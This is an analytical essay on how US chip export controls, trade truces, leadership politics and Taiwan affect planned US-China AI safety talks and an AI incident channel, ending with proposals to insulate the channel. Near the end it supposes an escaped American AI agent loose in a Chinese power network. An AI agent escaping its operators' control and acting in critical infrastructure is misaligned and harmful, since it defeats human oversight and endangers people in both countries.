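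By early December, China had taken no known measure that it described as a reply to the rule. On 24 November it extended for two months its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment. A Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was more cautious in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointing out that China still required export licences and banned sales to the American military.

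On 30 November China announced export controls on its most advanced humanoid robots, to start on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as retaliation for America's July restrictions on foreign robots. They may also have been an indirect answer to the chip rule, but China had already been adding controls on technologies in which its companies are strong. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026.

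This was much milder than China's reaction a year earlier. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China answered within weeks with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved these measures under the Busan truce.

Beijing may be showing restraint partly to keep Trump on its side. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration and see him as their best hope of stopping more. Bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

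The rule may also suit part of the Chinese government, which has been urging companies to use domestic chips, but their engineers keep choosing Nvidia's. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If foreign chips are harder to rent, other developers will have more reason to do the same.

Or Beijing may be waiting, since it tied its threat to enforcement and existing data centres have until February to get their licences. China's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence of what it will do if Malaysian sites start turning away Chinese customers.

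### Will Beijing trade safety for chips?

Linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and events in November partly support him. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury, which he runs, and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule for the Commerce Department to issue. The Treasury therefore helped restrict China's access to chips in the same week that Bessent joined Trump for talks with Xi, but Beijing did not cancel the talks.

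In practice, though, the subjects are hard to separate, because the same officials handle soybeans, tariffs and AI, often on the same trip. When Bessent met He Lifeng on 23 September, Bessent announced the extension of the trade truce and complained that China was buying too few American farm goods. That week Bessent also discussed the AI dialogue and incident channel with the Chinese leadership, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

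Some American critics fear that Beijing will use safety talks to obtain chips. Beijing did raise export controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva, but the record for 2026 doesn't show such an exchange. The largest American concession concerned the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse these sales and began judging them case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold AI talks four months later, in May.

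Washington became stricter after that. On 31 May, two weeks after the Beijing summit, it confirmed that foreign branches of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. By late November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If Beijing was offering safety talks in exchange for chips, it got very little in return.

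China doesn't need AI safety as a bargaining tool because it can threaten American factories by restricting rare earth exports, which has been much more effective. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year as part of the trade deal of November 2025, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025).

The critics have a stronger case about summits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites reports that Trump postponed tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters. Good relations can evidently delay export controls, and both leaders cite the AI talks as one sign of good relations.

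Chinese officials and scholars make the opposite complaint, that American attempts to contain China undermine cooperation. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are evidence against the simplest version of this claim, since he asked for coordination on AI safety on the day the rule took effect. The incident channel still does not appear to be open, but it wasn't open before 16 November either, so the delay can't confidently be blamed on the rule.

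Even if the talks continue, chip controls could make China less willing to share safety findings. Suppose Chinese testers find that a new domestic model is unusually good at breaking into computers. If they tell Washington, American officials might use the warning to justify another chip restriction. A cautious Chinese official would therefore keep the result quiet.

The American accusations of copying create a similar problem. In September, Washington accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones. They include DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose cooperation a warning system would need. ChinaTalk suggests that chip controls may also lead Chinese laboratories to try harder to steal model weights and research secrets, because they now have less computing power. More theft would give Washington a reason to impose more controls.

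### How much depends on Trump and Xi?

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. He meant it as a compliment, but the arrangement's dependence on the two leaders is also its weakness. The Biden administration's AI talks did not continue after it left office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and nothing agreed in 2026 requires the next president to continue the current talks.

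The Chinese side could change sooner. Xi faces no term limit, but the Communist Party will choose a new leadership at its congress in 2027, and the government will appoint its vice-premiers in March 2028. He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side in both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, is 71, past the age at which senior leaders used to retire. If he leaves, both will lose their most senior Chinese negotiator.

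Members of the US cabinet disagree about chips. According to CNA, Bessent complained before the summit that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict some of Nvidia's sales to China. The division is awkward for Beijing because Bessent, the main American official in the AI dialogue, is also pressing for tighter controls.

Claims that middlemen had diverted Nvidia chips to Chinese users added to the confusion over chip controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, strongly opposed strict controls. The long-delayed chip rule came out soon after the claims drew attention.

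Within eight days, Washington tightened its controls and the president rescued one of their best-known opponents. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought its aftermath could still cause a major escalation, despite the friendliest Trump-Xi meeting of the year.

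Congress is about to become a bigger obstacle to the talks. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push the administration to enforce or restore strict chip controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, could also cause a clash. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

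A law would also be harder to bargain away than a regulation. The Commerce Department suspended its rule on subsidiaries on its own, but Trump would need Congress to repeal a law. He could veto the bill before it became law, and its supporters would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

Democrats may be more supportive of the safety side of the talks. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported, though many of her colleagues would not go that far. Still, a member could consistently want both tougher chip controls and more AI safety talks, and might even think the controls make the talks more useful.

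Congress can also restrict cooperation through the budget. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special clearance. A similar clause for CAISI would keep America's best model testers out of the dialogue, whatever the president had agreed with Xi.

### Taiwan and the January deadlines

Taiwan is more likely than chip controls to lead Beijing to formally suspend the talks. Beijing suspended military talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024, both over Taiwan, but it tolerated a chip rule that Chinese companies say will hurt them.

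For now, Trump's approach to Taiwan helps the talks. In Shenzhen he told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account. But he does not control everyone who can cause a crisis. Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan as speaker of the House in 2022 despite the Biden administration's misgivings, and from January the party opposing Trump will choose the speaker. No such visit is known to be planned. Taiwan will also hold a presidential election in January 2028, and such elections have often raised tension with Beijing.

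Several deadlines fall close together this winter.

| Date | What happens | Why it matters for the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 in Miami | It is their last planned meeting before the truce expires |
| 29 December | China's controls on robot exports take effect | Washington may answer with new restrictions |
| Early January | The new Congress takes office | Chip bills have a better chance of passing |
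| 10 January | The trade truce expires, including China's pause on rare-earth controls | The officials who lead the AI talks would have to deal with a trade war |
| 27 January | China's suspension of its minerals ban ends | Beijing could use it to retaliate |
| 17 February | Existing data centres need licences under the chip rule | China tied its threat of countermeasures to enforcement |

The truce was already under strain by the end of November. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, on the grounds that China's factories produce too much. The two governments have also failed to set a date to start cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Guo Shan asked in her interview with CNA how they could discuss anything bigger if they could not manage even that.

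### What would protect the talks?

The new US-China Board of Trade is a useful comparison. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, at the same summit that produced the promise of AI talks. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a week after the chip rule came out, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Neither government has announced a working group for the AI dialogue.

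Farm trade is an easier subject, as George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, points out in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He adds that early results there could build trust. Yang doubts that the board's officials have settled much, but they had a narrow subject and a reason to meet, and they kept meeting while their superiors argued about chips.

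The maritime safety talks are better evidence because their subject is more sensitive. Officers from the two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times, so they were meeting on the day the chip rule took effect.

Each government could appoint permanent staff for AI talks who don't also negotiate tariffs. Most American career officials stay on after an election, so in January 2029 the American staff would still know whom to call in Beijing. They would have less authority than Bessent, and their Chinese counterparts would still need permission to say anything important. These limits matter less for technical working groups, which could spend months agreeing on what to put in an incident report without involving a minister.

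A jointly agreed text would also help, because the September promises currently exist as similar paragraphs in two separate government statements. A text of a page or two could name the responsible offices and commit each side to answering incident messages even when it has suspended other meetings. A government could still ignore that commitment, but it would be breaking a specific promise. Washington may be slow to approve a text, judging by the military memorandum, which was still unfinished in early December.

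With a fixed calendar, officials would not need a new political decision before every round. It would also give them what Kelly and colleagues call "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. But a government that wants to protest can cancel the next round. Video calls between specialists would be safer than ministerial visits, because so few people would notice a cancellation that it would make a poor protest.

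The two governments could also warn each other about measures they know the other will dislike. China says it gave advance notice of its robot controls to countries with which it has a dialogue on export controls, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Imposes Export Controls On Advanced Robot Technologies On Security Grounds* (2026), though it isn't clear whether the United States was one of them. Notice of a chip rule would have to be short, or buyers would rush to stockpile chips. Even a day's warning could help the officials who run the AI talks explain to their own leaders that the rule was not meant to humiliate them.

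### The case for keeping AI close to trade

Separating AI from trade bargaining could weaken the talks, because trade may be what keeps the leaders interested. The 2024 Geneva talks were separate from trade negotiations and ended after one meeting. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng had to meet about tariffs anyway, and they used those meetings to prepare the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists AI communication alongside farm goods, coal and flights among the results of the September summit.

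Trade also gives both leaders something to show at home. Trump can point to soybean sales in farm states, and Xi can point to lower tariffs. A successful safety dialogue mostly prevents accidents, which is hard to announce at a summit. Putting trade and safety in one package also gives each side a reason to keep its less exciting promises, because breaking one might endanger the rest.

This is a good argument for using trade talks to start AI cooperation and to get decisions from top leaders. It is a much weaker argument for tying the incident channel to those talks, because the two countries will need the channel most when relations are otherwise bad. If China stopped answering because the truce had collapsed, an escaped American AI agent in a Chinese power network would become more dangerous for both countries.

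The two governments could therefore keep Bessent and He as sponsors and move the daily work to specialists. Bessent and He would report on AI to the leaders at each summit, while the specialists would meet on their own schedule and the incident channel would stay open whatever happened to tariffs. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), published by a German investment site, relays a report that trade, AI regulation and Taiwan are all on the agenda for Miami. Naming the people who would answer the channel would be a small request for that meeting, and easier to meet before 10 January than after.
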